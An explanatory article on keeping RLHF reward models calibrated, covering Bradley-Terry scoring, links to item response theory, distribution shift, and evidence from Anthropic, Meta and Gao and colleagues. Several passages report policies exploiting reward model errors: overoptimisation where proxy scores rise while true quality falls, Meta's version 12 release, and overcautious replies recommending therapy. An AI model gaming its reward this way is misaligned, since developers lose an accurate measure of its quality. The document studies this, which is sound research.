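# Keeping reward models calibrated as language models improve

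## How preferences become a reward, and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF where no simple check can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes it as the dominant way to align a language model's outputs with human preferences.

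A reward model learns from answers written in one period and then scores answers written in the next. As the language model improves, it writes answers unlike the ones people compared, and the people comparing them may change too. Educational testing has a similar, much older problem. Exam scores should mean the same thing from year to year, although the questions change and some old questions become easier once they leak. Statisticians in that field have methods for detecting and correcting for such changes, and the formulas behind those methods are closely related to the one used in a reward model.

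### From two answers to a trained policy

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions tolerably well. Researchers call this model the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it writes the answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the training steps in an order that has changed little since. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked answers that the models had written to some 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and each pair yields one preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred.

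At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a simpler interface in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose the more helpful of two candidate replies at each turn, and marked on a graded scale how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Each label then records only which answer won, so the strength of a preference shows up only in how often judges pick one answer over the other.

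The annotated distribution is the set of prompts and answers that judges compared, together with how often each appeared. For InstructGPT, most of the answers came from the imitating model, and a smaller share came from policies already trained with a reward. The reward model learns its scores only from the judges' comparisons of these answers.

In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity that training maximises is

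$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write each of its answers, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the divergence is penalised. OpenAI's team added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

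This objective has an exact solution, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses in its treatment of RLHF:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and that their scores differ by 2. With $\beta=1$ the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as often as the other. With $\beta=0.5$ it does so about 55 times as often. The sizes of score differences therefore matter to training, as well as their order, and a reward model that gets the order right and the sizes wrong will still push the policy too hard or too gently.

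### The Bradley-Terry formula

What ties a score to a preference is a formula that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out for chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. For two answers to the same prompt with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$P(\text{judge prefers answer 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

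The S-shaped function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. If two answers have equal scores, each should win 50% of comparisons. For a difference of 2, $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135, and $1/1.135$ is 0.88, so the higher-scoring answer should win 88% of comparisons. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Chess Elo ratings use the same scale in different units. By the conversion that Bai and colleagues give, one point of reward difference equals about 174 Elo points, so a difference of 2 is about 350 Elo points.

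*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the reward model as logistic regression on score differences. The training loss for each label is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the model scores the first answer 2 points higher, it predicts an 88% chance that judges will prefer it. The loss is 0.13 if they do and 2.13 if they don't. When judges prefer the first answer 88% of the time, a score difference of 2 minimizes the average loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training should therefore make predicted rates match observed ones, at least for the kinds of pairs that the labels cover.

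The formula assumes that people's preferences reflect a single strength for each answer, so odds must multiply along a chain. If judges favour A over B by three to one and B over C by two to one, they must favour A over C by six to one. Lambert points out that real preferences can be circular, depend on how someone frames the choice, and drift during and after labelling. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, which seems about right.

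### Why rewards have no natural zero

Only the difference $r_1-r_2$ enters the formula. Scores of 3 and 1 predict a win rate of 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. More generally, take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and replace every score $r(x,y)$ by $r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$\big(r_1+c(x)\big)-\big(r_2+c(x)\big)=r_1-r_2,$$

so every prediction stays the same, and so does the training loss. Since judges never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, no preference label can reveal what $c(x)$ ought to be. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition from the statistics of choice: comparisons fix scores only up to a shift, and two scores are comparable only where similar comparisons connect them.

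The offset $c(x)$ doesn't affect policy training, because in the exact solution the extra factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ multiplies every answer to the prompt equally, and $Z(x)$ absorbs it. (Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy straight from preference labels without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation.) The offset does cause problems when people read an average reward as a measure of quality. Suppose a reward model's scores sit around 3 on coding prompts and around −1 on poetry prompts. If the mix of prompts moves from half coding to three-quarters coding, the average reward rises from 1 to 2, though no answer has improved. It is safe to compare two policies on identical prompts with one reward model, because the offsets cancel, but not to compare this year's average with last year's from a different reward model.

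The best evidence on how much the offsets matter in practice comes from data selection, where developers use a reward model to score a large pool of answers to many prompts and keep the top share as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt intact. But on a set of human-rated answers, it replaced between 23% and 50% of the answers in the top 30%, and the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the offsets in these models held some information about which prompts had good answers, although Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee this, because its loss leaves the offsets free. They also trained small models with and without an explicit target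 for each prompt's average rating. In the larger of the two sizes, the models without the target ranked pairs slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected answers rated 0.12 points lower.

Developers usually set the missing zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average. Before comparing several reward models, Bai and colleagues added an offset to each so that all had the same mean on a common test set. Either step sets one overall constant but leaves the separate offsets of individual prompts unchanged. Setting a scale properly requires fixed reference points, or anchors. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops this approach for a model related to Bradley-Terry.

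### Test questions on the same curve

Psychometricians, the statisticians of mental testing, use the logistic curve to model how a person answers a test question, which they call an item. In the Rasch model, a person with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta-b)$. Someone whose ability is 2 units above an item's difficulty answers it correctly 88% of the time. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) describes a correct answer as the person "beating" the item, and treats the model as a special case of Bradley-Terry in which every match is between a person and an item.

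The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Take an item of difficulty 0.5 and two students with abilities 0 and 1. If $a=3$, the weaker student succeeds 18% of the time and the stronger one 82%, so a single answer is quite useful for telling them apart. If $a=0.2$, they succeed 48% and 52% of the time, and the item is almost useless. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted this model to the results of 102 language models on standard benchmarks, treating each language model as a student. Many of the low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys.

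A further extension adds a floor $c$ for lucky guesses, which would be about 0.25 on a question with four options. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) shows that setting $c=0$ and $a=1$ reduces the three-parameter formula to Rasch's.

| Model | Who or what meets | Event | Probability | What the data leave free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | two answers to one prompt | a judge prefers answer 1 | $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ | a constant for each prompt |
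| Rasch | a person and an item | a correct answer | $\sigma(\theta-b)$ | one constant, added to all abilities and difficulties |
| Two-parameter | a person and an item | a correct answer | $\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$ | the constant and the unit of the scale |
| Three-parameter | a person and an item | a correct answer | $c+(1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$ | the constant and the unit of the scale |

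The kinship is closer than a shared curve. Hamilton and colleagues give two derivations of Bradley-Terry from the Rasch model. One of them treats the rival as the test: comparing answer 1 with answer 2 is like setting answer 1 an item whose difficulty equals the strength of answer 2. The other has two candidates sit the same test and looks only at the occasions when exactly one of them passes. The probability that it was the first is then

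$$\frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}},$$

and the difficulty of the test has dropped out. A prompt's offset disappears from preference labels in the same way. Yang and Ma run the argument in the other direction: they pair one student's answers to two different items, which removes the student's ability and leaves a clean comparison of the items.

Bradley-Terry has no separate discrimination parameter, so the reward scale absorbs it. Suppose two answers have true qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and judges notice quality differences with discrimination $a$, so that they prefer the first answer at a rate of $\sigma\big(a(q_1-q_2)\big)$. A reward model fitted to these labels learns $r=a\,q$, up to an additive constant. A one-point difference in reward therefore always corresponds to the same preference rate among those judges, but the difference in quality it represents depends on $a$.

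### Accuracy, calibration and validity

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the judge's preferred answer higher. Calibration is how closely the preference rates predicted from score differences match the observed rates. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, and *RewardUQ* (2026) uses it to complement accuracy. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average predicted rate and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Validity is how well the scores measure what the developers wanted to measure.

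A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the same answer in each pair, and the model always scores that answer 0.41 higher. That difference predicts a preference rate of 60%, so the calibration error is 30 percentage points. Multiplying all scores by about 5.4 would raise the difference to the correct 2.2 without changing any ranking, so an accuracy test could not detect the error. The error would still affect training. With $\beta=1$ and two answers that start out equally likely, the best policy under these scores writes the better answer 60% of the time instead of 90%. A developer who knew the factor could compensate with a smaller $\beta$, but if the model were underconfident on some prompts and overconfident on others, no single $\beta$ would correct both.

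A reward model can also be perfectly calibrated but worthless. If it gave every answer the same score, it would predict 50% for every pair. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders, so the observed rate would also be exactly 50%.

Reward models that are more accurate also tend to be better calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, and found that it correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The paper suggests that a model's confidence tracks correctness less well in such tasks because a tiny mistake ruins an otherwise good answer.

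Disagreement among labelers also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. In the example above, one judge in ten dissents, so a model that ranks every pair correctly would agree with only 90% of individual labels. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they judged independently, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single labeler between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement came from pairs that split the labelers evenly, and the higher one if every pair had the same level of disagreement.

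A reward model is calibrated with respect to a particular set of answer pairs and a particular group of judges. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against score difference and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They trusted this result only for answers like those in the training set, people like their crowdworkers, and scores within the range they had tested. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) states the first limit formally: calibration under one distribution of comparisons does not guarantee calibration under another. It adds that the preferences of a language model used as a judge may not match those of the people it stands in for.

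A reward model that is calibrated on one dataset may not be calibrated on another, and one reason is that calibration averages over different kinds of cases. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts, where a predicted 30% chance of rain can look right because it rains on 20% of such days in one season and 40% in another. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% for a group of pairs, half about code and half about everyday advice. If the true rate is 60% for code and 80% for advice, the prediction matches the group's average. If code then grows to nine-tenths of the pairs, the observed rate falls to 62%, although neither the model nor the judges have changed.

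A reward model can score well on accuracy and calibration and still lack validity. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A reward model that learned this preference would predict the workers' choices accurately and with calibrated probabilities, but would be a poor measure of honesty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Testing for validity requires evidence from outside the labels. Hofmann and colleagues, for instance, call a benchmark valid to the extent that it predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere, and they check whether results on one benchmark predict the ranking on another that targets the same capability.

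Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that many labels record no real preference. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Others have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from rating data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it concerns value-laden ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is plainly better. The flips also don't show which majority verdict was right.

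### Three ways for the signal to fail

Suppose a reward model predicts an 88% win rate for one set of answers over another, but the rate in a new round of labels is 60%. At least three things could have gone wrong, and they need different fixes.

The policy may now write answers unlike those in the annotated distribution, so the reward model has to extrapolate. In this case, called distribution shift, judges would still decide every old pair as they did before. Bai and colleagues saw signs of it when they looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold. The reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold, and one reason they gave was that their data held few answers of very high quality. They responded by collecting comparisons on their newest policies and retraining about once a week, for some five weeks.

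Or the judge may have changed and now gives a different verdict on the same pair of answers, which is called rater drift. Bai and colleagues did not keep their pool of crowdworkers fixed, and in one test the gaps between their models were narrower than in an earlier one. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but thought the pool or its expectations might also have shifted after weeks of talking to better models. Having current judges relabel old pairs would expose such a shift, whereas collecting new labels on new answers would only train the reward model to the new standard. If a judge becomes equally stricter about everything, their preferences stay the same, because both answers' scores fall by the same amount. Drift is harmful when it changes what the judge values, for example if they come to prefer brevity over detail.

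The remaining possibility is that the judge can no longer tell the answers apart, which in the two-parameter model means that discrimination has fallen. A preference rate of 60% arises when the answers differ by 0.4 and the judge's discrimination is 1, but also when they differ by 2 and the discrimination is 0.2. We therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether the answers are nearly equal or the judge is missing a large difference. Bai and colleagues give both explanations for the lower accuracy among their best answers. Sophisticated answers may take more skill to distinguish, and two very good answers are likely to be close in quality. Separating these explanations requires a better-equipped judge, such as a specialist with time and reference works. If the specialist reaches 88%, the original judges were missing a large difference, and buying more labels from them would only have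 estimated the 60% more precisely.

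## Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

A reward model can lose accuracy even if the judges never change their minds or make a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a model that predicts well on the distribution its labels came from isn't guaranteed to behave well on the distribution the optimised policy produces.

### Why the best fit moves

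Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the loss in a few lines. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy whose answers the judges compared, and $\pi_t$ the policy at some later point in training. For a reward model with parameters $\theta$, write $L_\pi(\theta)$ for the average Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers from policy $\pi$. Each policy has its own best parameters, the ones with the smallest loss on its answers:

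$$\theta_1=\arg\min_\theta L_{\pi_1}(\theta),\qquad \theta_t=\arg\min_\theta L_{\pi_t}(\theta).$$

With unlimited labels on the first policy's answers, training the reward model finds $\theta_1$. Scoring the later policy's answers calls for $\theta_t$, and by the definition of a minimum

$$L_{\pi_t}(\theta_1)\;\ge\;L_{\pi_t}(\theta_t).$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when $\pi_t=\pi_1$ and generally differ after the first update. More labels on the old answers don't close the gap, because they only make the estimate of $\theta_1$ more precise. The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, which depends on how far the policy has moved and how poorly the reward model's form fits human preferences.

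Suppose that quality depends only on length, and that an answer of $\ell$ hundred words has quality $4\ell-\ell^2$, which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can only fit a straight line, $r=w\ell$. The first policy writes answers of 100 and 150 words, with qualities 3 and 3.75, so judges prefer the longer answer 68% of the time. With unlimited labels, the reward model learns $w=1.5$, which predicts exactly 68%. Training then pushes the policy towards longer answers, until it writes answers of 250 and 300 words, with qualities 3.75 and 3. Judges now prefer the shorter answer 68% of the time, but the reward model still predicts 68% for the longer one. Its average loss has risen from 0.63 to 0.90, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring every answer the same. The best line for the new answers has $w=-1.5$, and the reward model could not have learned this from any number of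 labels on the old answers.

The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Ackermann and colleagues call the result covariate shift under model misspecification, meaning that the inputs change, the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, and the model can't represent that rule. If some setting did reproduce the true preferences, it would give the right preference rate for every pair, so no other setting could have a lower loss on any policy's answers. A language model also gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so unlimited labels on answers from $\pi_1$ would cover every pair and determine the true scores, up to a constant offset for each prompt. The same parameters would then be best for both policies, and the inequality would become an equality. In the example, a reward model that could fit a parabola would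 recover the whole curve from answers of three different lengths, including the downward half that the first policy never reached.

A reward model with billions of parameters can fit functions far more complex than a straight line. But it still gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent circular preferences, or a group of judges whose differing preferences can't be combined into one scale. Ackermann and colleagues simply assume that the human reward is "generally not in our hypothesis class". That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the resulting error is large.

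With a finite number of labels, accuracy can fall even if the model class contains the true preferences. The best policy's probabilities include the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, which applies to both answers in a pair. If it makes a high-scoring answer 55 times as likely relative to an ordinary one, a pair of such answers becomes about 3,000 times as likely relative to an ordinary pair. A kind of comparison with only a handful of training labels can therefore make up most of the comparisons the reward model has to score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same factor to turn the evaluation of a reward model on the new policy into a weighted prediction problem on the old one.

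Ackermann and colleagues also produced the effect in a toy problem. The policy picks a point in a plane, a bumpy function gives the true reward, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the first policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. Reweighting the old labels towards the current policy's answers let the policy keep improving. Using such a small network builds the derivation's premise into the experiment, so the result illustrates the derivation more than it tests it.

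### Early signs at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues tested how long a reward model's scores stay reliable as a policy is optimised against it. Their reward models were well calibrated on answers like those in the training set. They split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one model while also scoring them with the other. In one run, the two models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on similar labels can make the same errors.

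Human comparisons gave similar evidence. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy during training, its Elo scores rose less than the reward model predicted, and Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of the discrepancy to distribution shift. An earlier stage of the project shows how such a shift can affect the replies users see. The policy's scores on harmlessness prompts had climbed to the upper tail of the scores in the labelled data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the usual range. Many policies from that stage gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

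Distribution shift doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. The final reward model was trained on labels from all stages of the project, yet it agreed with judges on 74% of pairs from the original model, 70% of pairs from a model that picked the best of several samples, and 67% of pairs from the policies trained with reinforcement learning. It had fewer labels for pairs from the reinforcement learning policies, but better answers are also harder to tell apart.

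Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) warn in *LLAMA 2* that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it never sees the new policy's answers. Annotators delivered labels to Meta in weekly batches, and the team collected comparisons on its latest models before each new round of tuning. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. The paper gives no figure for the degradation, so the warning is best read as a report of experience.

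To check the reward models, Meta also had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the models' scores agreed well with the ratings. As a further safeguard, the team scored its policies with a more general reward model, trained on a range of open datasets, and saw no divergence between its scores and those of Meta's own reward models. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may have prevented a divergence. That is plausible, but they don't report a run with an outdated reward model, which would be needed to test it.

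### How far a policy can move before quality falls

Measuring overoptimisation properly takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then trained a policy against each proxy. Since the gold model never changed and its labels contained no random errors, neither rater drift nor label noise can explain the results.

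The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient of the same name.) To find the peak, set the derivative $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$ to zero, which gives

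$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Suppose that $\alpha/\beta=3$. The gold score then peaks at $d=e^2\approx7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It falls back to its starting value at $d=e^3\approx20$, or about 403 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. If the ratio were 4, the peak would be at 403 nats. A developer who slightly overestimates the ratio could therefore train far past the peak.

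Gao and colleagues interpret the constants tentatively. Some of the shortfall comes from selection. If a score is quality plus independent noise, training favors answers partly because their noise is high. When both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, a one-point gain in score raises quality by only 0.8 points on average. This kind of selection slows progress but never reverses it, so something else must cause the decline after the peak. Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mostly from answers moving outside the reward model's training distribution, as in the example of answer length, and that the $\beta$ term captures this.

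The results for different reward model sizes fit that reading. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. The derivation would lead us to expect this, since a larger network can represent the gold model's preferences more closely. But a larger network may also learn more from the same labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. With fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

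Surprisingly, the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same too. This is mildly reassuring for anyone training stronger models, though the evidence covers only two sizes and a single round of training. The KL penalty made training stop at a smaller divergence but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked much like ending the run early.

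The formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, and its distances don't carry over to other ways of optimising. For picking the best of $n$ samples, the law is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose that form using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then successfully predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. This is good evidence for the curve in their setting, which leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They warn that the laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

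A reward model's accuracy doesn't always fall during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model judge rewarded a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for its answers to questions with an answer key that the judge never saw. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap showed no sign of widening. Preferences about open-ended conversation may well behave differently, because the run was short and what counts as a correct answer doesn't depend on which policy writes it.

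### Reward models against later labels at Meta

The most detailed public figures on how reward models lose accuracy over time come from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted the model to be engaging in social chat, and annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Accuracy here therefore means agreeing with annotators about which reply is more engaging, not which is more helpful or true.

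For static chats, annotators read an existing conversation and compared possible final replies. For interactive chats, they talked to the character and compared its replies at each turn. Whenever a batch of labels arrived, the team trained a new reward model on all labels up to that date, and then tested every reward model on every batch. The batches date from 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024.

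| Chats | Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
| Static | October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| Static | November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| Static | December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.746 |
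| Interactive | September | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| Interactive | October | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| Interactive | November | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 | 0.632 |
| Interactive | December | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 | 0.650 |

The September reward model agreed with 72.5% of the labels in its own batch of static chats, but with only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% in the next three batches. On interactive chats, its agreement started at 60.8% and fell to chance within a month. Nie and colleagues attribute the especially poor results on interactive chats to "distribution shift or task complexity". In an interactive chat, the current model has written half of the conversation as well as the replies being compared, so a new model changes more of the reward model's input.

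Noisy labels alone can't explain the drop. If the December labels had been close to random, no reward model could have predicted them much better than the September model did. But on interactive chats, the reward model retrained on labels up to December agreed with 66.9% of the December labels, compared with 51.3% for the September model. On static chats, the retrained model agreed with 74.2%. The December labels therefore contained a learnable pattern that the September model had not learned. This reasoning assumes that the test pairs were not in the training data. Nie and colleagues say they keep evaluation conversations separate from training ones, though they don't repeat the point for this table.

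Label noise makes the drop look smaller than it is. Suppose that each label matches the majority view 80% of the time, and that the reward model's errors are independent of the annotators'. An observed accuracy of 74.2% then corresponds to 90% agreement with the majority, and 57.5% corresponds to about 63%. Another experiment in the same study, in which three annotators judged each pair, gives some idea of how much noise there was. The researchers trained reward models on these judgments and tested them against one randomly chosen label per pair. The best of the models that score each reply separately reached 60.2%, barely above the 59.0% of an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the corresponding figures were 71.0% and 66.8%.

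In the main table, the September model lost nearly all of its advantage in the first month and then stayed level. If the policy had moved steadily away from the labelled answers, the decline should have been steadier. Each batch may have had its own peculiarities. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that each batch captures relatively distinct preference patterns.

Retraining also caused little or no loss of accuracy on old data. The December model scored 74.2% on the September batch, slightly better than the September model itself. If the reward models had been too simple to represent the annotators' preferences, fitting the new answers should have worsened the fit to the old ones. Training on more labels could have hidden a small loss of this kind. Still, the figures suggest that Meta's early reward models were limited more by a lack of relevant data than by capacity, which fits the finite-label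 version of the argument better than the derivation with unlimited labels.

The table can't show how much of the drop came from the policy. Meta released a new version of the chat model between consecutive batches, but the prompts also changed because the team kept drawing new conversations from user traffic. Meta's figures combine the two effects, whereas *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits the shift into a part due to prompts and a part due to the policy's answers. Another Meta experiment suggests that the prompts matter. A model trained on conversations from the latest version's traffic achieved 10.6% greater engagement depth than one trained from the same checkpoint on conversations from earlier versions.

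The annotators' standards may also have changed. Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility of old and new labels to consistent guidelines, and the retrained models' good results on old batches suggest that standards did not reverse completely. But a flexible reward model could learn one standard for September's style of reply and another for December's, and the December annotators did not relabel the September pairs. Later reward models were also trained on more labels, so their advantage over earlier ones reflects the amount of data as well as how recent it is.

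### Version 12

An ageing reward model matters mainly when the policy exploits its errors, as Meta's version 12, released on 25 November 2024, apparently did. Before each release, the team calculated a reward model win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. It calculated separate rates for conversations from users and from Meta's internal testing. After launch, a seven-day experiment on randomly chosen users measured engagement breadth (roughly, how many users engage and how often) and engagement depth (how much they use the product once they engage).

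These win rates had overstated progress from the beginning. Meta compared replies side by side for six versions before the public launch. Annotators preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. Some of that gap is an artefact, because annotators who choose almost at random between similar replies pull the human figure towards 50%, while even a tiny difference in reward model scores counts as a full win.

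| Version | Release | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.38 | +3.5 |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.73 | +1.4 |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.09 | +3.8 |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.47 | +18.2 |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.12 | +19.4 |
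| 14 | Feb 2025 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.41 | +5.0 |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any release on user traffic, 70.7%, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, where the reward model usually scored its predecessor higher. Among real users, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to the user conversations used to build the reward model and pushed the policy toward responses that the reward model scored unreliably.

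Meta responded by limiting how hard it would optimise. The team now aims to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treats a large difference between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. According to the paper, versions 13 to 15 kept to these constraints and did better. But version 14, one of the most successful releases, reached 68.1% on user traffic, though it scored 64.0% under a second reward model that reads both replies together. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% before the limit existed, and depth rose by 18.2%.

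The difference between the two win rates distinguishes the failed release more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other release. This makes sense if overoptimisation exploits errors specific to one set of conversations, since a real improvement should appear on both sets. But Meta had only one clear failure, and it is easy to choose a threshold that fits a single case after the fact.

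## When answers reach the top of the annotated range

A reward model's errors do much more harm among the highest-scoring answers than among low-scoring ones, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A trained policy rarely writes answers that scored badly, so ranking those answers correctly hardly matters. But good answers are rare in the labelled data, and people often find them the hardest to judge.

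### How much weight the top scores carry

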